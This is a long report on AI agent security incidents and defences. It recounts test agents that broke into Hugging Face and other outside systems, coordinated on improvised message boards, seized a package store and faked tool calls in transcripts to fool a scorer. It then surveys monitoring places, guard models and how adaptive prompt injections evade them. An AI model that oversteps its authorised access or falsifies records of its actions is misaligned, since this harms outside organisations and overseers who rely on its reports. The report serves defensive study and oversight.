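The transcripts also show that agents recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

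### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, after several matching signals turned up in its security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. It then had other AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried commercial models first, but their providers' guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face could see from the log in detail what the intruder had done, but couldn't tell who was running it.

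OpenAI could have found out much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's report as a list of signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

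On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders rebuilt the store and reported the flaw to its maker, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

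After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. Two days later, a separate alert showed a group of agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. It took both companies' records to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

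### How far the records can be trusted

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them, and some succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found fake tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In these, the record didn't match what the agent had run. All the cases they found were small experiments. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and hardly ever about deceiving people.

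OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors use a different record. Either way, an operator is safer with a log the agent cannot reach. Hugging Face's record of what happened on its own servers didn't depend on the agents' own account.

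The investigators' report also has weaknesses. They couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come from a copy of the board, but claims about motives and deception depend more on the AI analysis.

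### Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and Medicare

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and went back to April. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model. Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As with ExploitGym, the agents were supposed to attack something, but the attacks reached organisations outside the test.

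The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in its own cyber tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's incident report in noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's research model.

In the third case, OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September.

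The table compares how long people took to recognise what agents had done. The Anthropic row gives the time until public disclosure, so Anthropic itself knew sooner than that.

| What agents did | Began | Who recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other at OpenAI | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About two weeks |
| Took control of OpenAI's package store | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | Nine days |
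| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About two days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | Nine days |
| Breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, public on 30 July | Up to four months |
| Accessed the Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, August | One to three months |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the quickest to respond. It was guarding a production system against intruders, but the attack still ran over a weekend before the company shut it down. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI believed its experiments were sealed off. When several signs suggested otherwise, its staff treated them as problems with a single machine or test.

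### What comes from the test setting

Some of these conditions are very unlikely in ordinary business use, such as in an accounts department. The agents' task in ExploitGym was to attack software, and OpenAI had removed the safeguards that would normally stop them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with budgets that lasted for days, and gave some of them impossible tasks. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

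OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its coding product, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. It also found that the product's guard model, which reviews risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI calls both sets of experiments preliminary, and in both it was testing its own safeguards against an attack it already understood.

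Other features of the incident could also arise outside a hacking test. The agents could reach more of the network than their operators thought, and the operators were slow to find out. The people affected, such as Modal's customer and the owners of the exposed logins, had no part or say in the experiment. Schneier, a security expert, compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. He asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US law on computer fraud.

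The first steps towards the incident also came from ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access, so it tried to break through the package store to get them. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

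Missing files and buttons are common in offices. Suppose the invoice agent can't open the order record because its login has expired, and it finds a colleague's password in the mailbox. If it uses the password, it may still pay the right supplier the right amount on time. The clerk would see nothing wrong, but the trace would show that the agent used a login nobody had given it.

### Why these cases give no rate for ordinary use

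Of these counts, only AISI's includes an exact number of runs. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%, and that range applies only to AISI's tests. An agent that sorts invoices with its safeguards on could have a far lower rate.

The runs at OpenAI influenced one another. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the message board, a few per cent at most. But of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A single discovery changed the behaviour of hundreds of agents within hours, so an average over all runs is a poor predictor of how the next batch would behave.

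Public disclosures can't replace a count either. They cover only incidents that a company recognised and chose or was obliged to publish, and they leave out the number of uneventful runs. OpenAI's figure of less than 1% compares two set-ups of the same test, so it doesn't show how often its customers' agents overstep. Even if only one run in a million went wrong, a service with ten million runs a day would have about ten incidents daily, and the delays in the table suggest that some of them would go unnoticed for weeks.

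## Where can agent traffic be inspected, and what does each place miss?

A check covers only the actions that pass through it. For the invoice agent, the company could put a check in any of five places: around the model, in the harness, at a gateway in front of the tool servers, at the exit from its network, or in the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core program that all other programs go through to open files, start programs and use the network. Checks near the model have more information about what an action is for than checks in the kernel, but they cover fewer of the ways an agent can act.

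| Place | What the check has to go on | What it can stop | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Full text of requests, results and proposed calls | A proposed call, or a result before the model reads it | What a tool does once it runs | Delay, often a second model's fees |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments, session so far | Calls that go through the harness | What a permitted script does | Separate set-up for every harness |
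| Gateway | Tool name, arguments, caller | Calls that go through the gateway | Local tools, direct connections | A critical service that holds many keys |
| Network exit | Addresses, and content only after decryption | Connections to unapproved destinations | Whatever stays on the machine | Decryption, upkeep of exceptions |
| Kernel | Files, programs, connections | Single system operations | The purpose of an operation | Administrator rights on each machine, some slowdown |

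### Around the model and in the harness

A filter around the model has the most readable evidence, though a guard model may not use it well. The filter can compare the clerk's request with the payment the model proposes, and it can remove a hidden line from an attachment before the model reads it. If the model proposes to run a script, the filter can inspect the command that starts it but not what the script then does. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which actions a control checks, puts proxies that handle only model traffic in the same class as no control at all. That seems too harsh, because a filter can prevent a payment by deleting the proposal, provided the harness acts only on what the filter lets through.

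A check in the harness runs after the model has chosen a tool and before the request leaves the machine. Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that a check here doesn't have to decrypt anything. It also covers local tool servers, which exchange messages with the harness without using the network. The check can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove sensitive data from the arguments (the values in the call).

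The drawback is that the security team has to build and maintain the same controls in each coding agent that employees use. Controls built for one agent no longer apply when an employee switches to another. For tool servers that a company runs itself, Gerstenhaber and Johnson recommend a further check just before the tool runs. Cloudflare's internal servers use one called WriteGuard, which allows reads, records permitted writes and blocks critical actions, whichever client sent the request.

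A harness also treats a tool call as one action, even if the call starts a chain of other programs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, where a common rule is that an agent must run the tests before it commits a change (records it in the project's history). If the agent writes the commit command into a script and runs the script later, a check that searches tool calls for commit commands finds none.

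### What a gateway gathers in one place

A gateway applies the same rules to every agent that uses it. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a free gateway from the company Tuskira. With every request, the agent sends a key for the gateway and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks the key and then the profile. If the profile doesn't include the requested tool, the gateway returns an error, logs the attempt and doesn't forward the call to the tool server. Otherwise, it takes the real password or token from an encrypted store and adds it to the outgoing request.

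Without a gateway, teams usually copy such credentials into a configuration file for each agent on every laptop, so anyone who obtains a file gets the credentials in it. Behind a gateway, the invoice agent never holds the payment system's login, so a hidden line in an attachment can't make the agent disclose it. The hidden line can still make the agent request a payment to the thief, and the gateway will add the login to that request unless a rule on the account number blocks it.

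A gateway has less context than a harness. It receives the calls but not the clerk's request, unless the company also sends its model traffic through the gateway, which Tuskira's product allows. Since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped sessions in July, the gateway has also had to link calls by the agent's key or a trace identifier. MCP now documents a convention for passing trace identifiers along in requests.

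A gateway is also an attractive target, because whoever takes it over gets the credentials for every tool behind it and may be able to change the log. Small configuration mistakes have large effects too. In Tuskira's gateway, anyone who steals a key that isn't tied to a profile can request any profile in the system. The demonstration set-up stores the text of model requests and responses by default, up to 1 MiB each, including any code or customer data in them. If the gateway fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them work without its checks.

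Most companies would probably still be better off with a gateway. Configuration files on dozens of laptops are points of failure as well, and they are harder to watch. With a central store, the security team can replace a leaked credential once instead of on every machine. But a gateway helps only with traffic that goes through it. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies also need controls beyond the gateway, at the earliest points they can trust.

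### Traffic that goes around the gateway

An employee can connect an agent to an unapproved MCP server with one line of configuration. MCP doesn't require a particular web address, so the connection looks like any other encrypted web request. Cloudflare sells a service that tries to find such connections at the network exit.

Encryption is the main obstacle to inspecting traffic at the exit. A device there can normally detect where a connection goes, when, and how much data it carries, but can't read the tool's name or the arguments. To read them, the company has to decrypt the traffic at the exit, encrypt it again, and set up its machines to accept this. Cloudflare's detection works only on traffic it has decrypted.

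Cloudflare's first method was to search its logs for "mcp" in host names and for common paths such as /mcp. This missed servers at ordinary addresses and sometimes matched unrelated services. *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* adds a search of the message for MCP request names, such as tools/call. That scan reads only the first 1,024 bytes, so it can miss a name that comes later.

The newer method looks for a header called MCP-Protocol-Version, which the July version of MCP requires on every request that a client posts to a server. The header is strong evidence of MCP traffic, but a request without it may still be MCP traffic, because protocol versions before June 2025 didn't define the header, older clients leave it out of their first request, and software that ignores the standard may never send it. Cloudflare's *MCP protocol detection and AI Security dashboard* describes a filter based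 on this method, still in beta, that lets administrators block all detected MCP traffic that doesn't come from their company's approved portal (Cloudflare's name for its MCP gateway).

Other headers help a gateway decide whether to allow a call. Besides headers for the method and tool name, Model Context Protocol now supports custom headers that carry values from the tool's parameters. If a payment server used one for the account number, a gateway could check the number against the supplier register without reading the message body.

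However, a header is only a copy of what the body contains. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires a server to reject a request if the protocol version in the header differs from the one in the body, but a malicious server can ignore that rule. A hijacked agent could send such a server the company's contracts in the body of a request whose headers look harmless. To catch this, the gateway has to read the body. For traffic from its portal, Cloudflare (2026) can scan what agents send to tool servers for sensitive data.

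The device at the network exit misses traffic that never reaches it, such as calls to a local tool server, though it may record connections that the server opens itself. It also misses traffic from laptops that connect from elsewhere without the company's network software. An employee can also bypass the portal's rules and log by connecting directly to an approved server. Preventing this reliably requires the server to refuse connections that don't come from the portal.

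Detection by headers works better against careless employees than against an agent looking for a way out, because a script can leave the header off. Forced routing is stricter because the company blocks all outgoing connections except those to the gateway and a few approved destinations. In a test by Toyoda and colleagues, it stopped both direct network connections that their agent attempted. The block applies regardless of a connection's purpose, so it also stops legitimate connections until somebody adds an exception. Each exception is a possible way out, as the package store was for OpenAI's agents.

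### Linking system operations to the model's words

The kernel's records show that a program opened a file or made a connection, but not why. Several research tools try to find the reason using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect these records to the model's output.

AgentSight monitors an agent without requiring changes to the agent's code. It attaches to the library that encrypts the agent's web traffic, where it can read requests to the model before encryption and responses after decryption. It also records the system operations of the agent and of every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It then links operations to responses by tracing which program started which, comparing their timing, and matching content, such as a file name that appears in both. An operation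 within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response is probably connected with it. A second language model checks whether the linked record fits the agent's task.

In one trial, the researchers told an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page whose hidden text made it send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its goal. The trial shows that the method can work, but one attack is too few to estimate a detection rate. AgentSight also only observes the agent and doesn't block its actions. On three programming tasks, it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

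AgentSight can't link an action to an agent when the action happens too long after the agent sets it up. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run an hour later. The script then opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight can't connect the attack to the agent because the agent didn't start the scheduler that runs the script, and the hour is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

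AgentLoupe handles this with labels kept in the kernel. It numbers each exchange with the model and labels the agent's running program with that number. Files that the program writes get the same label, as does any program that later opens or runs one of them. With these labels, Bao and colleagues traced the scheduled attack to the exchange that caused it. They also traced a harmful instruction that one session wrote into a file and a later session followed, like the false account number in the invoice agent's notes. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated programs.

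ActPlane uses similar labels to block actions. For instance, a program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, and a rule can stop programs with that label from connecting to the outside. In a test on 190 recorded runs of a coding agent, 114 of which broke a rule, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three kinds of check on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The difference came mainly from runs in which the forbidden step was inside a script or another file. Two thirds of the violations were of these indirect kinds, so the gap would be smaller for an agent that rarely runs scripts. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that broke no rule, though the checks on tool calls did so more often.

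A kernel normally refuses an operation with only an error code. When ActPlane did the same, the agent went on to comply in 31% of the cases ActPlane detected. When ActPlane also explained which rule applied and what to do instead, the agent complied in 98%. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. With 100 rules, it slowed a heavier task, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

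In a separate test on 361 office and assistant tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 when nothing restrained it, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file, or a change inside another service, such as an upload or a database entry. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

Monitoring the kernel on the invoice agent's machine misses changes made inside other services. The payment happens on another machine. The kernel records an encrypted connection to the payment server, but that record looks the same whether the money goes to the supplier or the thief.

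### How many routes each place covers

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. These include tool calls over the network or to local servers, programs that the harness starts, direct file and network operations, and work that the agent hands to another agent or to a scheduler. The researchers then worked out which paths a control would check in each of eight placements.

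| Placement | Always checked | Blocked without a check | Depends on set-up | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway plus forced routing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway plus forced routing, local tool servers included | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
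| Rule engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These scores count kinds of path, so they don't measure how much traffic each placement covers. The plain gateway checks only one path, the lowest score of any control, but that path carries every tool call the invoice agent makes if all four of its tools are on remote servers behind the gateway and the harness can do nothing else. The row for harness permissions plus a gateway probably understates coverage, since it counts as missed two paths that a gateway alone can check in some set-ups.

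Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own process performs directly
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs for a scheduler
- programs that keep running after the call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The last should matter less now that the July version of MCP no longer lets servers send unprompted requests. The first is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give a coding agent's file-editing tools as an example, but a harness that asks the user before each edit checks the edit, though not the file operations behind it.

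The researchers also tested the control by replaying 15 fixed actions through a harness called Pi, without a model, so that every run was identical. A separate eBPF sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and they compared that record with the control's own log. Any action in the sensor's record without a matching decision in the log had bypassed the control.

One set-up combined Pi's permissions with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the controls checked all of them. The other eight wrote files, started programs, connected directly to the network or accessed credentials, and took effect without being checked against any rule. An operator who read only the two controls' decision records would have seen no sign of those eight actions.

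With ActPlane as the kernel control, the result was almost the reverse. It checked none of the tool calls but seven of the eight other actions, one of which it stopped by killing a program as it started. The eighth, a message sent over the network protocol UDP, went unchecked because of a documented gap in ActPlane's coverage. These results suggest that the two set-ups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran them together. A kernel control could in principle check tool calls too, but only if it monitors the operations that carry them. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most a kernel control could cover, and ActPlane covered far fewer. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

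The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis alone. Two AI models helped the researchers draw up the list of paths. "Checked" means only that an action passed through a control point, so guardscope would count the payment to the thief as checked even if the gateway's rules allowed it.

Where a company needs to inspect traffic depends on what its agent can do. A coding agent writes and runs its own scripts, and controls on its tool calls miss much of what those scripts do, so it also needs a kernel control or a tightly closed sandbox. The invoice agent has four tools and no reason to run programs. If the company stops it from running them, forces its outgoing traffic through a gateway, and checks the account number there, a kernel control would add little.

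## How reliably can a second AI model judge an agent's actions?

A gateway that checks account numbers can stop a payment to a thief, but not an unrequested payment to the right supplier. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoice and the agent also pays next week's. Both payments go to an account on the supplier register. The second is wrong only because the clerk didn't ask for it, and catching it requires interpreting a request written in ordinary language, which a guard model can attempt.

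### From rating text to rating actions

The first guard models rated chat. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, sorts prompts and answers into categories of harmful content, and a tool call that makes a payment usually fits none of them. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on tool calls recorded in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces. Alibaba's chat guard, Qwen3Guard, caught 1.7% of the harmful calls. It still classified 71% of all calls correctly, because 71% were harmless and it passed nearly everything, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a guard.

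A guard for actions has to judge the same call differently depending on what came before it. For example, a call might pay the paper supplier £1,840 into an account ending in 4471. If the clerk asked for the payment and the order record shows that account, the call is right. If 4471 appears only in an emailed attachment, the call is probably fraudulent. If the clerk only asked whether the invoice had arrived, the call is wrong even if the account is correct. Sometimes the run doesn't contain the information the guard needs. If the supplier changed banks and confirmed it to the clerk by phone, the guard will probably flag a legitimate payment.

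Guard models for actions differ in how much of this context they use. Some judge a single proposed call before the harness runs it, so that it can still be stopped. Others judge the whole run so far, which can expose a harmful chain of steps that each look harmless. A guard can also compare the latest action with the user's goal and flag it if it serves a different goal. Most recent systems combine these approaches.

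Training data can teach a model to use the context. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generate pairs of runs with the same history up to the risky step, where one agent acts harmfully and the other refuses or finds a safe alternative. They add harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a payment tool as suspicious in itself.

### Comparing each action with the user's goal

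Meta released an early system of this kind in April 2025 and uses it in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts that look for hijacked agents. One, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans incoming text for the typical phrasing of attacks. Its predecessor tried to detect any attempt to redirect an agent but raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted.

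The other part, AlignmentCheck, gives a large language model the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action the agent has just chosen. At every step, the model decides whether that action clearly serves a goal other than the user's. The model needs no special training, only a prompt with a few worked examples and an instruction to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. In one recorded run, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. AlignmentCheck passed the agent's visit to the first site, then flagged its visit to an unrelated site the user hadn't mentioned.

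In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, the two parts together cut the attackers' success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Task completion fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the guards wrongly stopped about one in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Meta replayed old recordings, so agents could not recover after being stopped, and attackers could not respond to the guard. The recordings also contained only one style of attack.

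PromptGuard 2 takes less than a tenth of a second to scan a few hundred words. AlignmentCheck is slower, taking 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for the two checks in the website example. The smaller models Meta tried blocked too much legitimate work, so switching to a much smaller model isn't an easy way to save time.

AlignmentCheck relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Agents often state their motives. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, an agent writes that it is transferring money because a website told it to. But a deceived agent may give a reason that sounds legitimate, such as a supplier having changed banks. An agent may also tailor what it writes to an expected reader, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to falsify transcripts they expected a scorer to read. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

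### Judging each call before it runs

In January 2026, Mou and colleagues published TS-Guard, a model trained specifically to judge tool calls. It is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For each proposed call, it receives the user's request, the earlier steps and their results, and the tool descriptions. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

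The model trained on 2,193 labelled calls and wrote 16 answers for each. An answer's score was the fraction of three questions it got right, and training made higher-scoring answers more likely. Scoring all three questions produced fewer false alarms than scoring only the safety rating.

Mou and colleagues also built the test, which has 7,188 calls from three existing benchmarks. They don't list false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from their counts and accuracy figures. The table gives the results for the 1,220 AgentDojo calls, 352 of which were harmful.

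| Guard | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard, stopping unsafe and controversial calls | 89% | 7.4% |
| TS-Guard, stopping only unsafe calls | 53% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o caught every harmful call, but it did so by flagging most of the calls it checked. TS-Guard did much better, but it rated many harmful calls as controversial rather than unsafe. An operator who blocks only the calls rated unsafe avoids nearly all false alarms but misses almost half of the attacks. Results also vary between benchmarks. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things, TS-Guard flagged 46% of the harmless calls at the stricter setting.

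Zheng and colleagues, who share a laboratory and an author with the TS-Guard team, retested TS-Guard in August 2026. It again judged 92% of the AgentDojo calls correctly, but only 57% of the complete runs in ATBench, slightly more than Qwen3Guard's 53%. Its ATBench score was low partly because Mou and colleagues had trained it on single calls. But GPT-5.4 also scored only 66% on ATBench, and Zheng and colleagues' own guard scored 71% after training on data modelled on that benchmark's tools and risks.

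Guards for agents that operate a computer directly show a similar spread. *OSGuard* (2026) tests how well they sort single actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. One model made no mistakes on ordinary recorded runs, but on runs with added risks, the best guard scored 0.48 on macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect guard.

LlamaFirewall ends the run after an alarm. Mou and colleagues instead tried returning TS-Guard's analysis to the agent so that it could choose another step, and the agent then completed more of its users' tasks than it did with no guard. This gain came in runs under attack, where an unguarded agent often abandoned its user's task for the attacker's, so it wouldn't carry over to runs without an attack. In a test with a different agent, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating and 7% when it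 received the full analysis. A TS-Guard check takes 1.36 seconds on average, which adds about five seconds to the invoice agent's four tool calls and more than a minute to a 50-step job.

### Sending only unclear cases to a model

If a guard rereads an agent's whole record at every step, the total amount it reads grows faster than the record itself. In a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the record reaches 100,000 tokens, but the guard reads about 2.5 million. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reuses earlier judgements so that the guard can concentrate on new text. It calls a judging model only when fixed rules give no clear answer, and it requests a review if the model doesn't respond.

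*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents that install "skills", packages of instructions and scripts from third parties. Before an agent first uses a skill, ClawSentry checks it against rules, then has a model read it if the rules can't settle the case. While the agent works, ClawSentry first checks every action against rules. Unclear cases go to a single model call, and the hardest go to a second reviewer, which can search the agent's files but can't change them, run commands or use the network. ClawSentry also keeps a record of what it has refused, in case the agent rewords the request or tries another tool. The reviewer in the main tests was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

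Across 300 test runs, the rules examined 8,310 events. ClawSentry sent 1,036 of them to the first model check and 114 to the second reviewer, so model requests amounted to 13.8% of events. Wang and colleagues don't report the delay in seconds.

On 58 harmless tasks with harmless skills, agents completed 98.7% with ClawSentry and 100% without it. ClawSentry reduced completion more when a skill was poisoned. In a sample of 60 tasks, an agent completed 50% with a clean skill, 32% with a poisoned skill and no guard, and 25% with the poisoned skill and ClawSentry. Most of the drop from 50% to 25% therefore came from the poisoned skill, and Wang and colleagues attribute the last seven points to excessive blocking. Nobody was available to review actions during their test, so ClawSentry forbade every action it would have referred to a person.

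The next table collects the main results. Each guard's developers ran their own tests, with different agents and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

| Guard and test | Attack success, without and with guard | Tasks completed, without and with guard |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall, recorded AgentDojo runs | 17.6% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 42.7% |
| TS-Guard, ending the run, AgentDojo | 56.2% → 1.0% | 26.9% → 20.8% |
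| TS-Guard, giving feedback, AgentDojo | 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8% |
| ClawSentry with Codex and GPT-5.4, SkillInject | 39.6% → 2.6% | 83.8% → 83.1% |
| ClawSentry with Kimi CLI, SkillsSafety | 49.7% → 10.2% | 31.0% → 16.3% |

The SkillInject figures are for attacks hidden in ordinary tasks. Other researchers built that benchmark. Eight of the ten ClawSentry authors also worked on SkillsSafety, although Wang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as independent of ClawSentry.

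### What a 1% false-alarm rate costs

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.99^50). *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes another guard, likewise counts a harmless run as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step.

If TS-Guard raised false alarms as often as it does on AgentDojo, it would interrupt about 33% of harmless 50-step tasks at its more lenient setting and 98% at its stricter one. False alarms could be less frequent in everyday use, because guards tend to flag harmless calls more often when the history contains an attack, as it often does in this benchmark. Still, to interrupt no more than 5% of 50-step tasks, a guard could wrongly stop only about one harmless step in a thousand.

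A guard's mistakes aren't independent of each other. A guard that wrongly flags payments to foreign accounts will stop them every month and let most other work pass. It can still interrupt only 1% of steps on average, but those interruptions fall on fewer tasks, which may never finish. An operator needs to know which tasks a guard interrupts as well as how many.

Operators can reduce interruptions by asking the model to judge fewer steps. If it judges only seven of the 50 steps, roughly ClawSentry's proportion, a 1% error rate interrupts about 7% of tasks. The true figure is probably higher, because unclear cases are harder to judge and the rules can also be wrong. The invoice agent makes only four tool calls per invoice, so at sixty invoices a day, a 1% error rate causes two or three interruptions a day, or fewer than one if the guard checks only the payment call.

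### When attackers adapt to the guard

The detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the guard being tested. When attackers adapt to a guard, its detection rate tends to fall far below the published figure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the broadest test, in which Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to twelve published defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, many of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

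Smaller tests had similar results. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that with an injection detector called PIGuard in place, attacks on part of AgentDojo succeeded 4.9% of the time before the attacker adapted them and 52.5% afterwards. Half of the successful attacks took about five tries or fewer. The developers of a competing defence produced these numbers and had a reason to find weaknesses, but the numbers are consistent with the broader result. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that its own detector, which checks text for signs of harm, blocked none of 50 attacks on either of two models, even though the attacker had targeted only the models' refusals, not the detector.

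A perfect score before attackers adapt can also be misleading. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested an untrained judge that kept notes on the agent's run. It stopped every standard attack, but only because it rejected nearly everything, so the agent completed no tasks. Adapted attacks still succeeded in 12.5% to 37.5% of cases.

Text that misleads an agent can also mislead the guard model, because the guard reads much of the same untrusted text. For example, a false notice that a supplier has changed banks may mislead both. An attacker can also write text for the guard itself, such as a claim that somebody has already approved a payment. Using a different model for the guard helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

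AlignmentCheck reduces the exposure by not showing the guard tool results, although the guard may still see an attacker's words if the agent repeats them in its reasoning. This also removes evidence, so AlignmentCheck can't compare the new account number with the old one unless the agent mentions the old one. TS-Guard can make the comparison because it reads the tool results, but that exposes it directly to the attacker's text. The conflict is smaller for poisoned tool descriptions, since a guard can often judge a call without reading them. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a guard that never reads the suspect descriptions. In tests by the guard's developers, reworded attacks never succeeded and automated attacks rarely did.

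### Why keep a guard model as one layer

A guard model may still be worth paying for even if a determined attacker can get past it, because many threats don't involve such an attacker. A fraudster who emails the same invoice to thousands of companies may never test it against any particular guard. An agent that pays next week's invoice by mistake isn't trying to fool anyone, and may state plainly in its reasoning what it is doing.

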